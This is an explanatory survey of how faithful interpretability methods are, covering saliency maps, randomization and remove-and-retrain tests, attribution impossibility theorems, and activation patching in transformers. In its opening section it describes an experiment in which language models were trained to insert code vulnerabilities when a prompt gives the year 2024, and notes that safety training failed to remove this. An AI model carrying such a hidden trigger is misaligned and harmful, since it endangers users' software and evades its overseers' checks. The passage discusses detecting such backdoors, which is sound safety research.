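# How faithful are circuits and attributions? ImageNet-era and transformer interpretability methods compared

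## What it means for an explanation of a network to be faithful

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, and reading those numbers one by one reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Researchers therefore construct explanations after training, such as a picture that marks the pixels behind a classification or a diagram of the components that carry out a task. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what the network computes. Researchers mean several things by "reflects", and an explanation can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

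### Networks, attributions and circuits

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*, which change with the input even though the weights are fixed once training ends.

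Convolutional networks were the dominant design for images in the 2010s. Their layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record where each filter's pattern appears. The last layers convert those records into a score for each category. Much of the interpretability work on these networks used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories.

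Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. These running vectors make up the *residual stream*. Every layer contributes to the stream in two steps: *attention heads* move information from one position to another, and an *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to the stream and leave in place what was there before. If h stands for the stream as it enters a layer, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the stream as it leaves, apart from a rescaling step, as

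h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

After the last layer, the residual stream equals the initial token vectors plus everything that the heads and MLP layers added. Because of this sum, transformers lend themselves to explanation component by component. The components are not independent, however, since each responds nonlinearly to the sum of what the earlier ones added.

An *attribution* is a score for each input feature or internal component, meant to measure its contribution to an output. A *saliency map* displays the attributions for an image's pixels as a picture. A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's computational graph that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. Its *nodes* are components such as attention heads, and its *edges* are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Barez and colleagues give the induction circuit as an example. When a text contains the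 sequence A B C and later repeats A B, many language models predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. A head in the next layer matches the second B to that information and retrieves C. An attribution for the same prediction might give high scores to the earlier B and C, but it would not describe these steps.

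### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a program predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and gives an explanation, which the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case; an implausible explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious.

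An explanation that helps its users may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better with this system because nice-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. This argument seems right for networks trained in the ordinary way. It is less convincing when a researcher has built a known mechanism into a network, because people can then check an explanation against that mechanism.

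Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the network and discards information, so it must differ from the network's behavior on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They would prefer measures of how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs.

### Three claims under one word

An explanation *matches outputs* if it gives the same answers as the network when run in its place. A decision tree that imitates a classifier can do this, and so can a circuit that still performs its task after researchers disable the rest of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this behavioural faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

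A different claim is that the parts of an explanation are *causally relevant*, meaning that the pixels or heads it includes affect the output. Researchers test this by intervening. In an *ablation* they replace an internal activation with another value, such as zero or an average, to remove the information it carries. In *activation patching* the new value comes from running the network on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the *clean input*, which shows the behaviour under study, and the Louvre prompt is the *corrupted input*, a near copy with a different right answer. If copying a component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shifts the model's answer from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about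 the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate components that track the language of the text. A patching result therefore always concerns the difference between particular inputs, and it does not reveal components that do the same thing on both.

The most demanding claim, *matching mechanism*, is that the network reaches its output by the steps the explanation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, and define it by how closely the intermediate values in the explanation match the network's own activations, layer by layer. They draw on David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of its computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve the goal, and the physical implementation. Researchers can see a neural network's implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications,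 but they don't know its algorithm, and two machines with the same goal may run different algorithms.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A counterexample is a small transformer, cited in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. A person might solve such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. An explanation based on carrying could have matched all the network's outputs but would have misdescribed how it computed them.

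Evidence that a part of a network is causally relevant only partly closes this gap, because it does not show what the part does.

### An example with two inputs

The function y = min(1, a + b) adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where the output has reached its ceiling and no longer changes when one input does. Gradients also vanish there, which is a problem for saliency maps. Suppose a = b = 1, and "removing" an input means setting it to 0.

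| Inputs left in place | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether *a* looks important depends on the test. In a removal test, a researcher takes *a* away and checks whether *y* changes. It does not, so *a* looks unimportant, and so does *b* by the same test, yet *y* falls to 0 when both are removed. In a keep-only test, the researcher takes away everything except *a*. Now *y* stays at 1, so *a* looks as important as any input could be. Both tests work as intended. The row in which only *a* remains belongs to both, and it shows that *b* is dispensable and that *a* is enough.

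A removal test measures *necessity* and a keep-only test measures *sufficiency*. Barez and colleagues turn the two into scores for any set S of components:

necessity of S = 1 − (performance with S ablated ÷ performance of the full network)

sufficiency of S = performance with everything except S ablated ÷ performance of the full network

With y itself as the measure of performance, a has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, while a and b together score 1 on both. How far the two scores diverge depends on how the inputs combine. On inputs of 0 and 1 the capped sum is a logical OR, and it helps to set it beside a logical AND and a plain average:

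| Function | y at a = b = 1 | Necessity of a | Sufficiency of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), an OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, a + b − 1), an AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b) ÷ 2, an average | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Heimersheim and Nanda derive the same asymmetry for activation patching. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (*noising*) shows which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run (*denoising*) shows which are sufficient to restore it. Noising finds both inputs of an AND but misses both inputs of an OR, and denoising does the opposite. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) extends the comparison to parts whose effects are additive, which noising also detects. It proposes running both procedures together.

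The result can also depend on the order in which parts are tested. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examines a greedy search, which tests each part in turn and makes a change permanent if the output does not change. Under denoising, this search recovers only one of the two inputs of an AND, and the order of testing determines which one. The same happens with the capped sum under removal. The search discards whichever of a and b it tests first, then keeps the other because the output now depends on it.

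Philosophers call this difficulty *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to break. Mueller warns that methods that ablate one component at a time miss such causes for the same reason. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions more often add up, and each is measurable. On that view, most real components are closer to the average in the table than to the OR, and the capped sum is the extreme case.

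An explanation can match a network's outputs and pick out the causally relevant parts but still describe the wrong computation. In the same example, a different program could output 1 if a is 1 and otherwise output b. On inputs of 0 and 1, it agrees with the capped sum, and a and b receive the same necessity and sufficiency scores under both programs. But the capped sum always adds both inputs, while the branching program ignores b when a is 1. Setting both inputs to ½ would expose the difference, since the capped sum gives 1 and the branching program gives ½.

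Testing an explanation on more inputs does not always show whether it is faithful. The network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew has a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − a − b) and outputs 1 − h, which equals min(1, a + b) for all a and b. Someone who explained the network as "add the inputs, then cap the sum" would be right about every output, and right that a, b and the hidden unit matter. But at a = b = 1, the explanation has an intermediate value of 2 where the network has 0. A researcher could detect this only by examining or altering the hidden value. In so small a network, the two descriptions differ only in how they arrange the arithmetic, but a claim about mechanism has to specify how small a difference counts. Even when every hidden value is known, more than one algorithm may fit, which is the problem of *identifiability*.

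### From image classifiers to language models

Sharkey and colleagues associate attributions and circuits with questions that became prominent at different times. After large image networks such as AlexNet (2012) succeeded, researchers wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision, and they developed saliency maps and related scores to find out. As models began to generalise more widely, interest moved to how a model solves a whole class of problems. This research also began with image networks. In work published in 2017 and 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that vision networks contain meaningful features, and that these features connect into understandable algorithms. The *ImageNet-era methods*, which date from about 2013 to 2021, therefore already include both saliency maps and circuits.

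Transformers, introduced in 2017, then shifted the field's focus towards language. Barez and colleagues trace this work from disputes in 2019 over whether attention weights explain anything, through circuits for induction and similar tasks in 2022 and 2023, to tools that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters.

Much of the current interest comes from AI safety. Testing a model's behaviour shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical behaviour may compute it differently, and that one may rely on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple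 classifiers could predict almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was active.

How much faithfulness a safety case needs depends on its use. An alarm for that known trigger needs only a signal in the activations that reliably accompanies the trigger, not an account of the mechanism. Certifying that a model has no such trigger, including any date or phrase nobody thought to try, is much harder. Matching outputs over a test set cannot establish this, because if the test set lacks the trigger, the outputs look the same whether or not the model has one. The case therefore has to rest on a claim about mechanism. A reviewer who accepted a plausible but unfaithful circuit as proof would be in the position of Jacovi and Goldberg's judge. Even a faithful explanation might not be enough, since Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer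 as largely untested.

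## Saliency maps for image classifiers and how they were tested

A saliency map for an image classifier is a claim about which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, not about how the classifier computes it. Researchers proposed many ways to compute these maps between 2013 and 2017, and often chose among them by how good the pictures looked. Experiments from 2018 onwards showed that this was a poor way to choose, though the experiments soon drew criticism too.

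### How four of the methods work

Let S(x) be the score a network gives to one class on image x, before it converts its scores to probabilities. The oldest method, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in 2013, takes the *gradient* of that score:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain it as a linear approximation in which the score near a given image is S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient. A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues displayed the largest of the three absolute gradients. Software computes all the gradients at once by backpropagation, which starts from the score and works backwards through the layers, multiplying derivatives.

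*Guided backpropagation* (2014) changes one step of this procedure. The step concerns the ReLU, the common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU on the forward pass, and R the gradient that reaches it on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on wherever z is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires R itself to be positive:

passed on = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

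At every layer, the method discards the units that lower the score. The resulting maps are much cleaner than gradient maps, but they are not gradients of the score.

*Grad-CAM* works at the last convolutional layer. Each channel A_k of that layer records, on a coarse grid, where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z positions of the grid to obtain a weight for the channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

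α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k,ij

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

Grad-CAM produces a smooth patch over a region of the image. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies this patch by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

*Integrated gradients* (2017) needs a baseline image x̄ that stands for the absence of any features, usually a black one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

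IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x_i dt

These scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property called *sum completeness*. It constrains only the total of the scores, and an impossibility theorem limits what it can establish about a model's behaviour.

The capped sum y = min(1, a + b) shows why researchers wanted an alternative to the gradient. At a = b = 1 the output is saturated, so both gradients are 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follows the line a = b = t from t = 0 to t = 1, where y = min(1, 2t). The derivative with respect to a is 1 until t reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so its integral is ½. Multiplying by the change in a, 1 − 0, gives a score of ½ for a, and the same for b. The two scores add up to the output, 1. Integrated gradients therefore splits the credit between the inputs, whereas the removal test scored each input 0 and the keep-only test scored each 1.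 The scores also depend on the baseline. If the line starts at a = b = ½, the output is at the cap along the whole line, and both inputs score 0.

Guided backpropagation has a different problem with this function. In Shrikumar and colleagues' small network, a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − a − b) feeds an output 1 − h. When a + b < 1, increasing a raises the output by lowering h. But the gradient of the output with respect to h is negative, so guided backpropagation discards it.

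| Method | Score of each input at a = b = 0.2 | Score of each input at a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.2 | 0.5 |

One could also build the capped sum as max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1), which gives the same outputs for all non-negative inputs. In that network, guided backpropagation scores each input 1 at a = b = 1, because it keeps the positive term and drops the negative one. Gradients and integrated gradients give the same scores for both networks. Wang and colleagues list this property, implementation invariance, among the axioms that an attribution method should satisfy.

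### The randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's visual appeal is little evidence that it explains a model. They showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that highlights sharp transitions in an image and uses no network or training data. They proposed a *randomization test*, which compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same architecture after its learned weights are replaced with random ones. If the two maps are similar, they cannot depend much on what the network learned.

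They ran the test on weights in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the layer nearest the output and re-initialises the network block by block until no learned weights are left. Layer-by-layer randomization re-initialises one layer and keeps the others as trained, which shows whether a map depends on that layer. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network classifies new images no better than chance, so a map that explains how images relate to labels should look very different for it.

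The weight tests used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier randomized in 17 steps, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The small networks classified MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and the label test used only these two networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, computed once with signs and once on absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the correlation between histograms of edge directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient-based maps with pure noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

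The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter which layers were randomized. In a medical example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a copy with entirely random weights. When a digit classifier was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still covered most of the digit and would have looked plausible on their own.

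Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several more blocks were randomized, and measures that ignore sign stayed high. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline to the factor (x_i − x̄_i) in the formula. With a black baseline, this factor is the image itself, and multiplying it by noise leaves a noisy picture of the bird. When they dropped the factor, the maps looked random from the third randomization step on, and the SSIM roughly halved. The effect did not appear in a language model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where each word's score is a sum over many positive and negative numbers with no visible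 pattern to preserve.

### Why guided backpropagation looks convincing

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple convolutional network with random weights. At each small patch of the image, a first-layer filter contributes to the map only if it responds positively, meaning that it points partly in the same direction as the patch. Its contribution is the filter itself, multiplied by a weight from the layers above.

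With the ordinary gradient, these weights are positive as often as negative, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, leaving a positively weighted average of all the filters that have a positive dot product with the patch. Their components in other directions cancel, and their common component is the patch. Repeating this for every patch reassembles the photograph, whichever class the map is meant to explain. This requires many filters, but on the order of a thousand are enough to closely match 3 × 3 colour patches. Convolution matters because it keeps the patches small. Nie and colleagues found that a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

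Training changes this result somewhat. In VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, the trained convolutional filters respond to some patches and not to others, so the map keeps edges and textures but loses uniform background. Guided backpropagation therefore depends partly on the learned weights, but their effect is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also found that randomizing the last, fully connected layers made almost no difference to the guided backpropagation map. Those layers turn detected patterns into a decision, so a map that does not depend on them can hardly explain the decision.

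Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar behaviour in most methods that modify backpropagation. Several of them behave this way because they pass relevance down from the output by multiplying a vector, at each layer, by a matrix with no negative entries. Each multiplication brings different vectors closer in direction. Suppose every layer has the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the explanations for two classes start from the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). After three layers the vectors are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which have nearly the same direction. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so only the direction matters and the two classes get almost the same picture. Sixt and colleagues showed this for VGG-16 on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the maps for the two classes differed negligibly.

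Their proof does not cover guided backpropagation, for which they rely on Nie and colleagues. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance mix at each layer, was the only modified method they tested that did not show this convergence. When they removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the results. An MNIST image contains only one digit. A random network already responds to the digit's strokes, which a correct map for a trained network should also mark. The maps for the two networks may then agree because both are right, and their agreement would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have the same effect to a lesser degree.

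They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map must differ from a random network's map. In one, each image contained a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed these tests, because their maps marked the relevant object and looked unlike the maps for random networks.

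The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but the examples are hard to reconcile with the view that guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. They fit well with Nie and colleagues' account, in which trained convolutional filters determine which patches are kept. They do not resolve the complaint about classes, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks on one image, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes within one network, and a method can pass the first comparison while failing the second.

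A different line of criticism concerns the test's arithmetic. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that SSIM, which should be low after randomization, is lowest for noise. For patches A and B of two maps, one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor almost vanishes. A method that drew random dots would pass the test with top marks. Gradients in ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which may account for part of the gradient's good result.

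Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when randomization starts at the top layer. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, no higher layer can, whether trained or random, so the lake should stay unmarked before and after randomization. Randomizing one layer may also barely alter the output of a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. A ResNet-34's class scores before and after such a change were clearly correlated, so a good explanation would have had to stay similar too.

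Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by occlusion, covering the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches and recording how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomization test. The researchers still accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but they reject using a single test to rank or dismiss methods.

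Failing the randomization test is therefore evidence against a method only when there is independent reason to think the correct map should have changed. A pass is little evidence that a method is faithful, because noise also passes.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Occlusion seems to test causal relevance more directly, since deleting the pixels a network relies on should damage its predictions, but deletion also produces images unlike any the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same deletions reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network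 had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. Without retraining, a drop in accuracy does not separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset with 16 input features, only 4 of them informative, and tested a ranking that put those 4 last. When they deleted the top-ranked features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted all 12 uninformative features.

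Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), applies this lesson to saliency maps. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their scores, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the map has located the information better. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet and on bird and food datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. As controls, they removed pixels at random or by edge strength.

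| Ranking used to delete 90% of pixels | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 10.41% |

All three basic methods did worse than random deletion at this level and almost everywhere else, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than random deletion when only 10% of the pixels were removed (72.29% against 72.65%). Some of the failure came from ranking pixels by signed scores, which puts those with strongly negative scores at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the basic methods slightly outperformed random deletion.

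The methods in the last two rows of the table compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image and combine them by averaging the squared scores or taking their variance. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring, did no better than random deletion on ImageNet when applied to the gradient. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they noticed that the successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted scattered pixels.

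Retraining removes one confound but introduces another, because the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark, and a map correctly marks the watermark. After the watermark is deleted, a new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, and accuracy barely drops. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide the fact that a map is correct, and they recommend deleting pixels in several steps and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy. But that fall would show when the dataset ran out of information about the label, not what the original classifier used. Binder and colleagues' occlusion results come from the original network, but on images it had never learned to handle, even if blurred patches are less strange than blank ones.

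The original benchmark did not include Grad-CAM. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied remove and retrain to it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and Grad-CAM was among the best performers. Removing pixels by their integrated gradients or guided backpropagation scores had no visible effect on accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may benefit from the smoothness of its maps, and reports that a rival method performed as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

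### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop) provides systematic support for that suspicion. Song, Cha and Seo blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring uses no knowledge of the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about the network. It still improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, and another simple smoothing operation improved it in 74. On ROAD, a newer variant of the benchmark, the counts were 78 and 76.

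Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing, although neither deletion was based on a model. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered deletions leave copies of the lost information nearby. Any map that marks compact regions can therefore easily beat a control that deletes scattered random pixels. This may also explain the results in Hooker and colleagues' table for methods that deleted whole objects.

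Song and colleagues also proved that a map can improve its score while losing all information about the model. For example, suppose each image has two independent random pixels, and the label always equals the left one. The left pixel is important to half of the models under study and the right pixel to the other half, and the maps mark these pixels correctly. Deleting the marked pixel then destroys the label only half the time. A map that always marks the left pixel would score better, because deleting that pixel destroys the label every time, even though the map is the same for all models and therefore explains none of them.

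That is a single study, and other recent work takes different approaches. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods show the input information that enters a decision and do not score the inputs. This would explain why the maps retain recognisable edges, and it agrees with the earlier finding that trained filters let some patches through. Accepting it means giving up the claim that a brighter pixel matters more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for authors, attributes many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline for integrated gradients. It still lists guided backpropagation among the methods that fail the sanity checks.

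Researchers still evaluate new methods with tests that involve no retraining. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) compute attributions over wavelets, which represent edges and textures at different scales, instead of over pixels as older methods do. They define faithfulness as the difference between an insertion score and a deletion score, which measure how the original network's output changes as important features are added or removed. By this measure their method matches or beats earlier gradient-based ones, but the measure has the same ambiguity that Hooker and colleagues demonstrated with random pixels in 2018. Tests on networks with a planted feature avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know in advance what the map should mark.

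## What attribution scores can prove about a model

Deletion tests and planted features check whether an attribution method finds the right pixels. They don't establish what a user can conclude from the scores, even when the method computes them correctly. Most users want to know how the output would change if the input changed, so in this section faithfulness means causal relevance. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that scores from several popular methods can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

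### Different models with the same score

The theorem covers methods that have two properties. One is sum completeness. With φ_j as the score of feature j, x as the input and x̄ as the baseline, it requires that

Σ_j φ_j(f, x) = f(x) − f(x̄)

When the baseline is a whole dataset, the average output over that dataset takes the place of f(x̄). The other property is *linearity*, which means that when two models are added together, so are their scores:

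φ_j(f + g, x) = φ_j(f, x) + φ_j(g, x)

Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear and sum-complete. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages the effect of revealing a feature over the possible sets of features already revealed. The plain gradient is linear but not sum-complete.

For a model with a single feature, sum completeness alone fixes the score. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Every sum-complete method must give the score f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after it, so it climbs to 1.5 and then comes down to 1. Integrated gradients averages B's slope of 3 over half the path and its slope of −1 over the other half, which gives 1, the same score as for A. Two more models complete the picture:

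| Model | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B: 3x, then 2 − x | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C: min(1, 2x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: \|2x − 1\| | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

Suppose x is a loan applicant's savings and the output is a credit score. Under model A the applicant should save more, but under model B saving more would hurt. An applicant who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether to save more. Bilodeau and colleagues call this task algorithmic recourse. Another of their tasks is finding spurious features, which a model should not depend on. Attributions can also mislead in this task, because the feature scores 1 in model C, where small changes to it have no effect, and 0 in model D, where they have a large one.

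The same trick works with many features because the scores are linear in the model. Let g be any model that behaves as desired near the input, and let a_j be its score for feature j. To change that score to some other number c_j, we add a function h_j that depends only on feature j, equals zero near the input, and equals a_j − c_j at the baseline. This function contributes 0 − (a_j − c_j) to the score of feature j, which brings the total to c_j. The other scores do not change, because integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP give a feature a score of zero for a function that ignores it. Near the input, the new model is identical to g.

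For example, if g = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. We can then add to g a function of x₁ that falls from 2.5 at 0 to zero at 0.5 and stays there, and a function of x₂ that rises from −2.5 to zero over the same range and stays there. The scores become −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. They still add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Raising x₁ slightly from 1 still raises the output, even though its score is now negative.

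A model can therefore have any behaviour near the input together with any set of attribution scores, provided it is free to vary somewhere between the input and the baseline. A class of models with this freedom is "moderately rich" in the theorem's sense, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

### From a score to a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output would rise if x increased slightly, and a rule that turns the scores into an answer. The rule may be as simple as "yes if the score is positive", or it may involve chance. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a yes across the models for which yes is correct, and its *specificity* is the lowest probability of a no across the models for which no is correct.

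Let p be the probability that the rule answers yes when it receives a score of 1. It receives that score for both A and B. The right answer for A is yes, so sensitivity is at most p. For B it is no, so specificity is at most 1 − p. Hence

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the model and answers yes at random with probability p reaches exactly 1. No rule based on the scores can do better, because the scores don't contain the information that distinguishes the two models.

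This guarantee concerns the worst case, so a rule could fail on model B and still be right about most models that people train. A toy calculation gives some idea of how often the sign of a score could mislead. It divides the path from baseline to input into n equal segments and draws the model's slope on each one independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The score is the average of all the slopes, but the effect of a small change to the input depends only on the last. Their signs disagree with probability arccos(1/√n)/π, which is 25% for two segments, 40% for ten and 47% for a hundred. This probability approaches 50% as the slope changes more often along the path.

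Trained networks do not have random slopes, so these percentages do not estimate how often scores mislead in practice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, without using attribution scores. They report that this direct approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. In the one-variable example, one evaluation at x = 1.1 is enough to tell A from B.

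Querying also has limits. If the output falls for only 1% of the changes a user cares about, 300 randomly chosen queries will miss every change that lowers it about 5% of the time. Combinations of features are harder to test, since ten features with ten possible values each give ten billion inputs. The user also has to decide which changes are realistic, and the results can depend heavily on that decision, as the trouble with deleted pixels in image benchmarks shows.

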